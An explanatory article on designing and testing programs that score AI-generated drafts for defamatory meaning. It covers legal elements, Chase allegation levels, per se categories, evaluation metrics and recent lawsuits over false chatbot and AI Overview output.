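# Scoring defamatory meaning, innuendo and defamation by implication in generated text

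## What a defamation scorer has to judge

Defamation is the legal wrong of harming someone's reputation by telling other people something false about them. The written form is called libel and the spoken form slander. Courts built the rules around newspapers, letters and gossip, where a person chose the words, and now apply them to text written by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Publishers and AI companies therefore have a reason to check such text before showing it to readers. A defamation scorer is a program that does this by estimating the risk that a draft conveys a damaging meaning about a real person, including a meaning that no sentence states outright.

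### The elements of a claim

A defamation plaintiff must prove several separate points, called elements, which American states divide up differently. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) let a suit over Google's AI output go forward and listed that state's five elements: the defamatory character of the statement, its publication to a third party, its reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding of its defamatory character, and injury. Tennessee's list, which the same opinion quotes, focuses more on the publisher's state of mind. It requires that the publisher knew the statement was false and defaming, recklessly disregarded the truth, or was negligent in failing to find it out. A workable composite has five parts: publication to others, identification of the person, defamatory meaning, falsity and fault. Many claims also require proof of injury.

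A program can judge identification and defamatory meaning largely from the text. A meaning is defamatory if it tends to lower an identifiable person in the eyes of others. Courts decide what a text means by considering how an ordinary reader, neither naive nor eager for scandal, would understand it, so the wording is most of the evidence. A text can identify someone without naming them. "The treasurer of the Millbrook food bank" identifies one person as surely as her name would, while a common surname without context may not identify anyone.

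Publication, in the legal sense, means that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject. A draft has not reached anyone yet, so a scorer assumes that it will. In court, publication can be disputed at length. Google argued that Starbuck had not alleged who received the output or in what circumstances. Adams answered with facts that could not be found in the output itself, including that two people had approached Starbuck about what Google's tools had shown them.

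A scorer also can't tell from the draft alone whether a statement is false. Take an invented charity treasurer, Dana Hale. If a draft says "Hale pleaded guilty to theft", only a record of the case can show whether she did. In American cases the person suing usually has to prove that the statement was false, while in England the publisher has to prove that it was true.

Fault concerns what the publisher knew and did. The usual American minimum is negligence, which a note on the legal-news site Mondaq explains as whether a reasonable publisher would have acted differently. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which has little to do with spite and means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence of fault tends to be in emails and complaint logs. James Keene, an author and television producer, is suing Google over its AI Overviews,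 the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint of October 2026 alleges that the Overviews kept repeating false claims about him until at least late September, long after he had alerted the company. The wording of any one Overview would not show that Google had been alerted or that the claims had continued afterward.

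Some claims require injury, which occurs only after the text is published. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026), a post on a blog by American law professors, reprints part of the complaint in *Murray v. Alphabet*, in which a Utah man alleges that an AI Overview invented accusations of sex crimes against him. He describes losing clients and contracts, and says his cleaners stopped coming to his house when their mother learned of the accusations. A scorer can only estimate how likely such consequences are. American law does much the same for some kinds of accusation. Adams notes that Delaware excuses the plaintiff from proving special damages (specific losses) in certain categories.

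American law also limits liability to statements of fact, meaning claims that evidence could prove or disprove. "Hale is the dullest treasurer in Ohio" is an opinion, while "Hale took $40,000 from the charity" is a statement of fact. "I think Hale is a thief" is also a statement of fact if readers would gather that the writer knows of a theft. Context also affects whether a claim counts as fact. In Keene's case, Google argued that the content of an AI Overview should not count as a statement of fact at all, according to the Chinese-language World Journal report *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*.

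### Damage without an accusation

A draft can harm Hale without accusing her of anything. An insinuation is a damaging hint that readers can recognize from the wording alone, as in "Since Hale became treasurer the charity's accounts have been full of surprises, and so has her driveway." Innuendo, in the strict legal sense, is a damaging meaning that only readers who know some outside fact will see. For example, "Hale spent Friday evening at 14 Mill Lane" damages her only among readers who know that the address houses an illegal casino. Defamation by implication is a false and damaging meaning that arises from statements that are each literally true. For example, "Hale became treasurer in March, and by June $40,000 had vanished from the charity's account" suggests that Hale took the money, when in fact a hacker did.

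A scorer can catch the driveway example by reading carefully, but to catch the Mill Lane example it needs a fact that isn't in the draft. The missing $40,000 is hard to catch for a different reason. A checker who looked up Hale's start date and the charity's bank balance would find both correct and might stop there.

### What goes in and what comes out

A scorer receives a draft and, in better-equipped setups, the source documents behind it. It returns a score, the damaging meaning it found, and a reason. For the sentence about March and June, it might return 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, the meaning "Hale stole the money", and a note that the draft puts her appointment next to the loss although no source connects the two. The meaning is at least as useful as the score, because an editor can disagree with it or see which clause to change, and would have to guess at the problem from the score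 alone. Guard models, the classifiers that AI companies run on a chatbot's output, often return little more than a category label.

A scorer that has the sources can catch a draft that claims more than they support. Sergii Grybniak, who had sold crypto assets to investors, sued Google and X over AI output of this kind. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had charged him with fraud and with failing to register the offering. A federal court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations undecided, and he then settled without admitting or denying them. The AI output said a federal court had found that he committed securities fraud. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, the law professor Eugene Volokh examines a sample answer that cited both the SEC and a court, and concludes that it seems right about the SEC but wrong about the court.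 A scorer with the court record could have found that discrepancy without knowing whether Grybniak had misled anyone. Volokh adds that people often sue newspapers over the same kind of error.

The score is only an estimate of risk, because a verdict would need evidence on publication, falsity and fault that a draft does not contain, and would depend on where the case was heard. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court rejected a claim over a false ChatGPT output. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that one ground was that a reasonable reader in the recipient's position could not have taken the output as fact. Volokh has argued that a known risk of error does not settle the matter. *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) quotes him pointing out that the law treats rumour and gossip as damaging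 even though everyone knows they are unreliable.

German courts have treated Google's AI Overviews differently. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes a Munich ruling of May 2026 that held Google directly liable for Overviews because an Overview reads as a self-contained statement. In June, a Berlin court deciding a trademark dispute treated Overviews as a new format of search result, not as Google speaking for itself. The facts differed, since the Berlin summary repeated other sites accurately and the Munich one contained connections that no source had made. No higher court has settled the question, and a program can't settle it, however well it reads drafts. A scorer can usefully pick out the drafts that deserve an editor's or a lawyer's time before anyone else sees them.

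### Why generated text needs the check

A language model can write fluently about a real person even when its material is about different people. Search Engine Journal describes how this happens in AI search. The system retrieves documents that match a person's name and details such as role, institution and city, then writes one continuous account from whatever it retrieved. If two people share enough of those details, the system cannot reliably detect that the documents are about different people.

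This happened to a doctor in Aachen who had been a chief physician and professor until June 2026. People who searched for the reason he left were shown a serious criminal allegation against him, and follow-up searches returned several paragraphs on the legal aftermath. The proceedings were real, but they concerned another former university professor, and the court could confirm the mix-up from its own records. On 24 September 2026 it ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of the answer. It issued the order on an emergency basis without first hearing Google, which can still challenge it. A fact-checker who verified that the proceedings had taken place, but not whom they concerned, would have passed the answer.

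Lawyers who spoke to The Daily Record (2025), a legal and business newspaper, sort the defamation risks of generated text into hallucination (the system makes something up), juxtaposition (it combines true facts about different people), omission (it leaves out context, which changes the meaning), and misquotation. Juxtaposition and omission can create a risk even when every individual fact is accurate.

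The number of American lawsuits over such output is small but rising. Volokh keeps a running count, and in June 2026 The Volokh Conspiracy listed the two Grybniak suits as the eighth and ninth. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, which collects his posts on the subject, showed no higher count in mid-November 2026. A year earlier, The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, gave "at least six" over two years. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) also listed six, three against Google and one each against Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are private tallies, and the tracker asks readers to report anything it missed, so nine is best treated as a minimum. The count also doesn't measure how often models produce defamatory text, because people don't sue over answers they never hear about.

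### How researchers measure a scorer

To test a scorer, researchers run it on drafts that people have already labelled as defamatory or harmless, choose a threshold score above which the program raises a flag, and count the agreements. Suppose there are 1,000 drafts, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamatory | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 40 | 910 | 950 |

The base rate is the share of drafts that are defamatory, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 of 80, or 0.50. Recall is the share of defamatory drafts that the scorer flags, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, because the scorer flags more drafts of both kinds, defamatory and not.

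F1 combines the two in one figure, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for each class. For the harmless drafts in the table, precision is 910 of 920 and recall is 910 of 950, which gives an F1 of about 0.97. The macro-F1 is then (0.62 + 0.97) / 2, or about 0.79. Readers who see a score of 0.79 should check whether it is the macro-F1 or the F1 for defamatory drafts alone, since the easier harmless class raises the average considerably. Accuracy is even less informative, because this scorer labels 950 of the 1,000 drafts correctly and a program that never flagged anything would do the same.

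AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen defamatory draft scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If two defamatory drafts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the defamatory draft scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

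Test sets often contain a far larger share of defamatory text than a publisher would meet in practice, so a scorer's precision is lower in use than in testing. If the scorer in the table kept its recall and false-alarm rate but only 5 of 1,000 drafts were defamatory, it would catch 4 of them and raise about 42 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 0.50 to roughly 0.09, and an editor would read about eleven flagged drafts to find each defamatory one.

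## Working out what the text says about the person

Before estimating how damaging a draft is, a scorer has to work out what readers will take it to mean. It gathers everything the reader will see, lists the meanings an ordinary reader might take from it, and writes each one as a proposition about the person. For a news item about Dana Hale, the charity treasurer, one proposition might be "there are grounds to investigate whether Hale stole from the food bank". A list of alarming words can't replace these propositions, because "Hale", "police" and "theft" can appear in an article that clears her.

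English judges also write meanings out in this way. In the Court of Appeal's *Paul Currie v Soho Theatre Company Limited* (2026), a comedian sued a London theatre over a press release it issued after his show. The release described verbal abuse of Jewish audience members and mentioned that the theatre was consulting the police. The trial judge, Nicklin, wrote that it meant that Currie had verbally abused Jewish members of the audience and aggressively demanded that they leave, that there were grounds to investigate whether he had committed a crime by doing so, and that his conduct was antisemitic, appalling and unacceptable.

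Nicklin classed the allegations of abuse and of grounds to investigate as fact, and the criticism as the theatre's opinion. Currie wanted the words "because they were Jewish" added to the factual part. The appeal judges held that Nicklin could reasonably treat that motive as opinion, since a writer usually has to infer what someone else was thinking. A scorer also needs to separate fact from opinion. For example, "Hale only took the job for the money" may well be opinion, depending on the context.

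### Reading the whole publication

The rules for finding a meaning are old, and English courts now usually take them from a list of thirteen principles in the High Court's *Koutsogiannis v The Random House Group Ltd* (2019), another of Nicklin's judgments. Under one principle, the court reads the publication as a whole, in the place and form in which it appeared. For a news article, that means reading the headline, the body, the captions and the visible words of any links.

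The rest of a text can remove an accusation that one passage makes. Lawyers call the damaging passage the bane and the passage that cures it the antidote. Suppose a headline reads "Treasurer questioned over missing $40,000" and the article explains that police have cleared Hale and charged a hacker. A reader who finishes the article will not think that she stole the money. Context can also make a text more damaging, as when an editor puts Hale's photograph in a row of photographs of convicted embezzlers.

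The passage that removes a defamatory meaning (the "antidote") can be far from the passage that creates it (the "bane"). In *Koutsogiannis*, a former trader at the bank UBS sued over a book about the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. His lawyer relied on pages 146 and 147, which described his role. The publisher's lawyer pointed to pages 403 and 438, which reported that the UK's financial regulator had found he did not behave dishonestly. A scorer that cuts a long document into chunks and scores each one alone would never assess those pages together.

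The law assumes that the ordinary reader of a book has read all of it, and judges admit that this is artificial. Readers online often see only part of a publication. Soho Theatre put its press release on its website with notes to editors, which said among other things that the incident was not part of the performance. It also put the release on Twitter, without the notes. A scorer should treat two such versions as separate drafts. It is also prudent to score the headline and preview text that social networks will display, even though a court might read them together with the article.

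### Neither naive nor eager for scandal

The best-known account of the ordinary reader comes from *Lewis v. Daily Telegraph Ltd* (1964), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. On 23 December 1958, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail reported on their front pages that the City of London Fraud Squad was inquiring into a company called Rubber Improvement. Both newspapers named its chairman, John Lewis. The inquiry was real, but Lewis and the company argued that readers would conclude that both were guilty of fraud. Two juries awarded them a total of £217,000.

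The Law Lords held that the words could not mean guilt and upheld an order for new trials. Lord Reid imagined ordinary people discussing one of the reports. One might say that if the fraud squad is after these people, they must be guilty. The others would tell him to be fair and wait to see whether the police charged anyone, because the company's affairs might be in a mess through carelessness. They might add that they wouldn't trust Lewis until the matter was cleared up. Reid placed the ordinary reader between the unusually suspicious and the unusually naive, and looked for the most damaging meaning that people within that range would take from the words.

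Under the *Koutsogiannis* principles, a reasonable reader does not pick out one bad meaning where innocent ones are available, but it is also naive always to choose the milder meaning. A scorer can follow both principles by first discarding strained readings, then looking for the most damaging of those that remain.

This reader is also less careful than a lawyer. Lord Devlin observed in *Lewis* that lawyers accept an implication only when it is necessary, whereas other people read implications in freely, especially unflattering ones. He gave the example of a man seen going into a brothel. A lawyer could point out that he might have had an innocent reason, but nine people in ten would not think of one. A language model that has learned to qualify its answers may wrongly apply the lawyer's standard and report that the text "does not actually state" anything improper. The instructions should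 therefore tell the scorer to judge what a reader would believe afterward, even if the text does not prove it.

Devlin's speech also gives a rule for merging duplicates in the list of meanings. He treated two meanings as distinct if the publisher would need substantially different evidence to prove them. "Hale stole the money" and "Hale helped herself to the charity's funds" should therefore be one entry, because they need the same evidence, while "The police are looking into Hale" should be a separate entry.

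Who counts as an ordinary reader depends partly on where the text is published. In *Johnston v League Publications Ltd and Others* (2014), Sir David Eady held that readers of a specialist publication may bring background knowledge to it. A scorer should know whether a draft is going to a trade newsletter or a general news site. Meanings that depend on an outside fact known only to some readers need separate treatment.

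### Repeating someone else's accusation

Generated text is full of phrases such as "according to reports" and "users have alleged", which give the publisher little protection in English law. Under the repetition rule, a court interprets a repeated accusation by looking at the underlying accusation. Devlin said in *Lewis* that a publisher who reports a rumour must prove that the rumour is true, not just that people were spreading it.

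A scorer can apply the rule by removing the attribution before writing the proposition, so "Neighbours say Hale robbed the food bank" becomes "Hale robbed the food bank". The scorer still has to copy the content of the rumour accurately, because a rumour that the police suspect Hale is less serious than a rumour that she is guilty. Devlin also insisted on that difference.

The attribution should go into a separate field because it can affect the defences. English and American law both protect fair and accurate reports of court cases and other official proceedings, so "prosecutors told the court that Hale stole $40,000" may be safe to publish where "neighbours say" is not. Because this protection depends on accuracy, the field should record who made the accusation, in what setting, and whether anyone has ruled on it.

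### How strongly the text accuses

The three allegation levels also come from *Lewis*. Devlin remarked that, depending on what their words meant, the newspapers might have had to prove that there was an inquiry, that there were reasonable grounds for it, or that Lewis was guilty. In *Chase v Newsgroup Newspapers Ltd* (2002), the Court of Appeal restated these as guilt, reasonable grounds to suspect, and grounds to investigate, which English lawyers now call Chase levels 1, 2 and 3.

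| Level | Proposition about Hale | What an English publisher would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guilt | Hale stole the money | That she stole it |
| 2. Grounds to suspect | There are reasonable grounds to suspect that Hale stole the money | Facts that made suspicion reasonable when the text appeared, normally including something Hale did |
| 3. Grounds to investigate | There are grounds to investigate whether Hale stole the money | Facts that justified an inquiry |

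The existence of an official inquiry may be enough to prove the weakest level, according to the Law Gazette's *The three degrees, suspicious minds and hearsay*. It would not be enough to prove the other two.

A headline's wording can mislead a program about the level. In June 2000 the Sun ran the front-page headline "Nurse is probed over 18 deaths" about Elaine Chase, a children's nurse. "Probed" looks like level 3. But the Sun also compared her with Beverley Allitt and Harold Shipman, who had both murdered patients, and described the children's graves as holding the key to a mystery. When the newspaper's lawyers proposed "grounds to investigate" as the meaning, the judge called this hopeless, and the appeal judges agreed that the Sun had clearly gone further. The Sun then had to defend level 2, and it relied on a list of complaints that other people had made about Chase. The courts struck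 out that part of its defence because accusations by others do not in themselves show that suspicion is reasonable. By then the police had concluded that there were no grounds to suspect her of hastening any death.

Readers may also infer a more serious level of allegation than the text states. Devlin thought it "about three-quarters true" in practice that people hear an allegation of suspicion as an allegation of guilt, particularly when the language is loose. But he did not think a bare report of an inquiry should be read as an allegation of guilt, which is two levels higher. If ordinary people assumed guilt whenever the police investigated, he reasoned, it would be almost impossible to publish accurate information about anything. A scorer can therefore start a plain sentence about an inquiry at level 3 by default, and move it to a more serious level if the text gives readers a reason for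 suspicion, such as a comparison with a known criminal.

The boundaries between the levels are blurred. *TJM v Chief Con* (2022) describes the levels as points on a continuum, and one judge settled on "cogent grounds to suspect", which falls between guilt and ordinary suspicion. In *Jameel, Abdul Latif Jameel Company Limited v The Wall Street Journal Europe* (2003), about an article linking a businessman and his company to terrorism, the court found the boundary between levels 2 and 3 unclear. A program that confuses those two levels makes a smaller error than one that confuses either with guilt, so a fair test would penalise it less.

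Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X concern AI output that allegedly moved an accusation from one Chase level to another. The cases are American, so the Chase levels do not govern them, but they are useful for describing the error. The SEC had sued Grybniak for fraud, alleging among other things that he exaggerated how many people used his online marketplace. As The Volokh Conspiracy recounts, he asked the court to rule in his favour on fraud without a trial, and the judge refused because the facts were in genuine dispute. The settlement that followed included a $100,000 penalty. According to his complaints, the AI output turned the undecided allegation into a statement that he had been "legally held responsible" for deceptive conduct, which is a level 1 meaning that also implies a judge had ruled against him.

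The legal vocabulary may have made the error easier to make. The settlement barred Grybniak from violating two parts of a statute that the SEC calls an antifraud provision. He argues that those parts cover negligence and require no intent to deceive. A lawyer might see the distinction, but an ordinary reader will take "fraud" to mean deliberate dishonesty. Checking that the draft and the source both contain "SEC", "court" and "fraud" would miss the error, so the scorer should record the status of each claim (alleged, admitted or found by a court) and compare it with the source.

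### One meaning or several

An English judge has to choose one meaning, even though readers understand the same text differently. Nicklin decided what the Soho Theatre release meant before the theatre had filed a defence. Appeal judges exercise "disciplined restraint", so they leave the chosen meaning alone if it is within the range of reasonable ones, even when they would have preferred another.

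In American courts, a judge decides whether the words can reasonably bear the defamatory meaning, and if they can, a jury decides whether the people who received them understood them that way. Some courts also apply an endorsement test when the damaging meaning is only implied. England once used a similar division, and in *Lewis*, people applying the same test to the same few sentences reached opposite answers. The trial judge let the juries consider whether the words implied guilt, and both juries apparently found that they did. Four of the five Law Lords then held that no reasonable reader could find that meaning, with Lord Morris dissenting.

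A scorer based on the English approach would return a single meaning, while one based on the American approach would list possible meanings and estimate how many readers would take each. Suppose that 100 people read a short item about a police inquiry at the food bank. Seventy conclude that there are grounds to investigate Hale, 20 that there are grounds to suspect her, and eight that she is guilty, while two learn nothing about her. A scorer limited to one meaning would return "grounds to investigate" and omit the fact that eight readers thought she was guilty.

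Keeping the whole distribution is safer for a program that works before publication, provided it does not average the levels. If half the readers of another draft think Hale is a thief and half notice nothing, the average might look like mild suspicion, a meaning nobody took. The scorer could instead report the most common meaning and the most damaging one that a minimum share of readers would take. An editor needs a short answer, and two sentences are easier to use than a table of probabilities. The minimum is needed because, under the *Koutsogiannis* principles, it isn't enough that someone might read the words in a defamatory sense. The courts quoted here give no percentage, so the publisher has to choose one.

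### Warnings and disclaimers

Chatbots usually carry a notice that their answers may be wrong. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. In May 2025 the Georgia court found no defamatory meaning, partly because OpenAI explicitly warned users about inaccurate output, as Mondaq explains. Riehl never republished the claim, and Walters testified that it caused him no actual damage.

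The Munich Regional Court gave less weight to users' caution in its ruling against Google, case 26 O 869/26. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* quotes a press account of the ruling. Two publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews tied them to scams and subscription traps, in one case in an answer that opened with a confident "Yes". Google argued that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a person who makes a statement is not normally excused because others could disprove it by further research, and it granted a temporary injunction.

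The cases differ in their legal systems and their facts. Riehl was one user in a chat that displayed warnings. The Overviews appeared among search results and gave direct answers to people's questions. Neither decision supports a general rule that a warning makes an accusation harmless or that a warning never matters.

If an AI agent writes a paragraph about Hale and posts it on a company blog or sends it to a mailing list, readers won't see the warning in the chat window. Under the English principles, a court would look only at the publication and its context, so a notice on the operator's screen would not affect the meaning. The reasoning in *Walters* would also be hard to extend to those readers, because nobody warned them. The case left open whether Riehl himself could have been liable if he had passed the output on unchecked, a question Mondaq raises.

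A scorer should receive the draft as its final readers will see it, and ignore any warning that will not appear in the published version. If the published page does carry a notice, one that answers the accusation directly, such as "We found no evidence that Hale took the money", is more likely to work as an antidote than "AI can make mistakes", which leaves a reader free to believe that the accusation is correct.

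### Who plays the reader

The scorer needs a source for the ordinary reader's reaction. The cheapest is a language model, which the scorer can query many times. Legal researchers have begun to test, on related problems, whether models' answers match those of ordinary people.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments on how people judge negligence, consent and contracts, with models in place of the participants. A model shown two versions of a story together can skew its answers towards consistency or towards the result the researcher seems to expect. Arbel avoided this by using a fresh session for each simulated participant and assigning versions at random. Across roughly 10,000 simulated judgments, the models reproduced some patterns that contradict legal textbooks. When judging negligence, for example, they gave more weight to what people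 customarily do than to costs and benefits, as human participants had. They were better at identifying which factors matter than at estimating how much. For a scorer, this suggests trusting a model's judgment that a comparison with Shipman makes a story worse, and being more sceptical of its estimate that 35% of readers would infer guilt.

A later study, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), directly compared the answers of 26 models and 500 people to 25 questions, such as how many weeks someone should have to wait for a criminal trial. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave an ideal amount. The models gave only estimates of the reasonable amount, and each answered every question 20 times, for a total of about 13,000 answers. The models' answers often fell within the range of the human ones but varied less. They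 also tended to favour governments and corporations, and were closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

The lack of variety is a problem for anyone using a model to estimate how readers' interpretations are distributed. If three of 20 independent readers (15%) took a text to mean guilt, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Twenty answers from one model are a weaker guide because they aren't independent, and given the narrowness that Patel and colleagues found, the model may never produce a reading that many people would. Adding other companies' models helps less than one would hope, because earlier research cited in the same study found strong similarities between models too. The tilt toward government could matter if it made a model more likely to treat a police accusation as true, though the study's numerical questions can't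 show whether it does.

Neither study asked a model what a news story implied about someone, so the evidence on how well models read potentially defamatory text is indirect. Human annotators could check the models' readings. Short online tasks can be cheap, although Arbel stresses how expensive surveys and mock juries are. Patel and colleagues paid participants an average of $12.57 an hour for a survey that took under seven minutes, or about $1.40 each. At that rate, 500 people would cost around $700 before the recruitment platform's fees. But human annotators are too slow for an agent that has to publish within seconds. It would be sensible to have people read a sample of drafts in advance, measure how far the models' readings differ from theirs, and use the models for daily work.

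The question put to the reader needs as much care as the choice of reader. Nicklin reads a publication before he looks at the meanings each side proposes, so that their arguments don't influence his impression. A model should likewise read the draft before anyone mentions a suspected accusation. The question should be in everyday language because, as the judge noted in *Charman v Orion Publishing Group Ltd and others* (2005), ordinary readers may not think in phrases such as "reasonable grounds to suspect". "What did you learn about Dana Hale?" is a better opening question, and the scorer can translate the answer into an allegation level.

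Annotators also need to separate what the text conveys from their opinion of the conduct it describes. In *Koutsogiannis*, Nicklin imagined a book group whose members argued about which bankers deserved to be called criminals but could agree entirely on what the book said the bankers did. If annotators rate how badly Hale behaved, their answers will mix the meaning of the draft with their own moral views.

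## Grading how damaging the meaning is

Suppose a scorer concludes that a draft means "Hale stole $40,000 from the food bank". It must then estimate the gravity of that meaning, which is how much it would damage Hale if readers believed it. Gravity does not depend on how likely the accusation is to be false or how many people will see it. For example, a made-up accusation of murder is grave even in a blog post with three readers.

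American courts treat four kinds of accusation as defamation "per se", meaning that they are so plainly harmful that the plaintiff can skip part of the usual proof. These categories help a scorer notice serious accusations, but courts did not design them to rank accusations by severity.

### The four per se categories

Lawyers most often cite the version in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement is not binding on its own, but many state courts follow it.

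| Category | The Restatement's test, in short | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | An offence that would carry a prison sentence in the place of publication, or that public opinion regards as involving moral turpitude (shameful or depraved conduct) | "Hale embezzled $40,000" | "Hale parked in a bus lane" |
| Loathsome disease | A sexually transmitted disease, or another loathsome and communicable disease, that the person has now | "Hale has syphilis" | "Hale has diabetes" |
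| Unfitness for a trade or profession | Conduct, characteristics or a condition that would make the person less fit for their lawful work or office | "Hale can't read a balance sheet" | "Hale cheats at golf" |
| Sexual misconduct | Serious sexual misconduct | "Hale pressured volunteers for sex" | "Hale kissed a man at the Christmas party" |

Which accusations fall in the crime category depends on local law, so an accusation of growing marijuana could qualify in one state but not another. New York's version covers only a "serious crime".

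New York's definition of a loathsome disease is wider than the Restatement's. In *Nolan v State of New York*, Mazzarelli (2018) quotes the state's highest court as defining the term to cover diseases that are contagious or that people attribute to "socially repugnant conduct". A non-contagious disease could therefore count if people attribute it to such conduct.

An accusation belongs in the professional category only if it bears on the person's work. Cheating at golf reflects badly on Hale's character but has little to do with her bookkeeping, while the same accusation against a golf professional would belong in the category. The Restatement includes honorary offices, so Hale's role at the food bank would count even if it is unpaid.

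A scorer must also identify the exact meaning of a remark before applying this category. In *Brown v. Gatti* (Gillette, 2006), a dermatologist, Timothy Brown, sued a patient's lawyer for telling the press that a malpractice verdict against Brown sent a message to doctors who "aren't board-certified". Brown held certificates in dermatology and two kinds of pathology, and argued that the remark implied he had none. The Oregon Supreme Court read the whole article and decided that the lawyer meant only certification in plastic surgery, which Brown lacked. A scorer that tagged the remark "professional unfitness" without working out which certification it referred to would have missed the issue that decided the case.

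The sexual category originally protected women. New York still words it as "unchastity to a woman", while the Restatement's version covers accusations of serious sexual misconduct against anyone.

### What the label does in court

In New York and many other states, people who sue for defamation normally have to show special damages, meaning the loss of something with economic value. *Tort Law* (2013), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, describes the per se categories as a narrow exception to that requirement. If the accusation fits one of them, the law presumes damage.

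In some places, the exception matters less for written text. The Restatement uses the four categories only for slander and would let people sue over any libel without proving financial loss. New York courts also apply the categories to print, as Mazzarelli did with a newspaper advertisement.

The American constitution also limits the presumption. Mazzarelli explains that if the subject is of public interest and the publisher did not act with actual malice, even a plaintiff with a per se claim must prove some actual injury. That injury can be humiliation or mental anguish, and she held that a plaintiff who proves emotional distress doesn't also have to prove harm to reputation.

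The label therefore determines what a plaintiff has to prove, but it is a poor measure of how bad the accusation is. Shoplifting and serial murder are both crimes, but an accusation of serial murder is far more damaging. A damaging accusation can also fall outside all four categories, as in *Yonaty v Mincolla* (Mercure, 2012). Mark Yonaty alleged that a woman had spread a false rumour that he was gay or bisexual, hoping that his girlfriend would hear it, and that the rumour ended the relationship. His slander claim failed because the court decided that the rumour fitted no per se category and he had not claimed any financial loss. A scorer that gave a gravity of zero to everything outside the list would have treated that rumour as harmless.

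### How the categories have moved

Until 2012, New York's appeal courts treated a false statement that someone was gay as a fifth per se category. In 1984 one of those courts, the Second Department, explained that many people still thought homosexuality immoral and that the law itself penalised gay people in areas such as immigration and military service.

In *Yonaty* (2012), Justice Mercure, writing for New York's Third Department, rejected the rule that falsely calling someone gay is defamatory per se. He reasoned that the rule put gay people in the same class as criminals. By then the US Supreme Court had struck down laws against gay sex, and New York had banned discrimination based on sexual orientation and legalised same-sex marriage. The Second Department did not abandon its own 1984 ruling until December 2020, so for eight years New York courts treated the same false statement differently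 depending on which part of the state the case came from.

In *Laguerre v. Maurice* (2020, available on FindLaw), a former church elder alleged that his pastor had told about 300 members that he was gay and had watched gay pornography on the church's computer, and had used these claims to persuade the congregation to remove him. The court found that neither statement fit any category of defamation per se, so he needed to allege special damages and had not. Misusing the computer was not a serious crime, and the court did not treat the claim that he had done so as an attack on his profession. Yet an elder could easily lose his standing in a congregation that believed that claim.

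New York's courts reached the opposite conclusion on HIV. In 2013 the state's Division of Human Rights ran an advertisement telling people with HIV about their legal rights. It showed a photograph of Avril Nolan beside the words "I AM POSITIVE (+)". Nolan did not have HIV, and the photographer had sold the picture to an image library without her permission. The state argued that attitudes toward people with HIV had changed, as they had toward gay people, and that the advertisement was sympathetic.

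Mazzarelli disagreed on both points. In her view, a false report that someone has HIV is defamatory per se because a significant part of society still treats people with HIV badly. She relied partly on studies from 2014 and 2015 which found that people feared getting tested because of how others would react to a positive result. She also disliked the word "loathsome" and stressed that the disease isn't shameful. The sympathetic tone was no defence because nothing in the advertisement suggested that Nolan was uninfected. According to Art Leonard Observations' *Court Orders New York State to Pay Brooklyn Woman $125,000*, Nolan received that sum later in 2018.

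The two rulings on sexuality and HIV rest on somewhat different reasoning. Mercure considered public opinion, but he gave great weight to state policy on what people ought to think, and held that remaining prejudice could not justify the old rule. Mazzarelli asked mainly how people actually behave. A scorer that estimates damage needs to use her approach, since a prejudiced employer can still turn someone away. It should also record that the estimated damage depends on prejudice, so that the publisher doesn't mistake a prediction about readers for a judgment that the condition is disgraceful.

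Anyone using a language model as the grader should tell it the place and date of publication. Otherwise, a model trained on decades of case law may apply a rule that courts have since dropped.

### England's serious harm test

In England, by contrast, a statement is not defamatory under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 unless its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A business that trades for profit has to show serious financial loss, or the likelihood of it. The Act also abolished the rule that let people sue for slander without proof of loss over a claim that they had a contagious disease. Five years later, Mazzarelli kept New York's version of that rule.

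The UK Supreme Court explained the test in *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd* (2019). Bruno Lachaux sued several newspapers over reports of his former wife's allegations that he had abused her. The newspapers argued that he had to prove serious harm as a fact, and could not rely only on the words' tendency to damage his reputation. The court agreed with them about the law, but they still lost because the trial judge had been entitled to infer serious harm without testimony from anyone who thought less of Lachaux. The judge could infer it from the gravity of the allegations, the size of the readership, and the likelihood that the articles had reached people who knew Lachaux or would come to know him.

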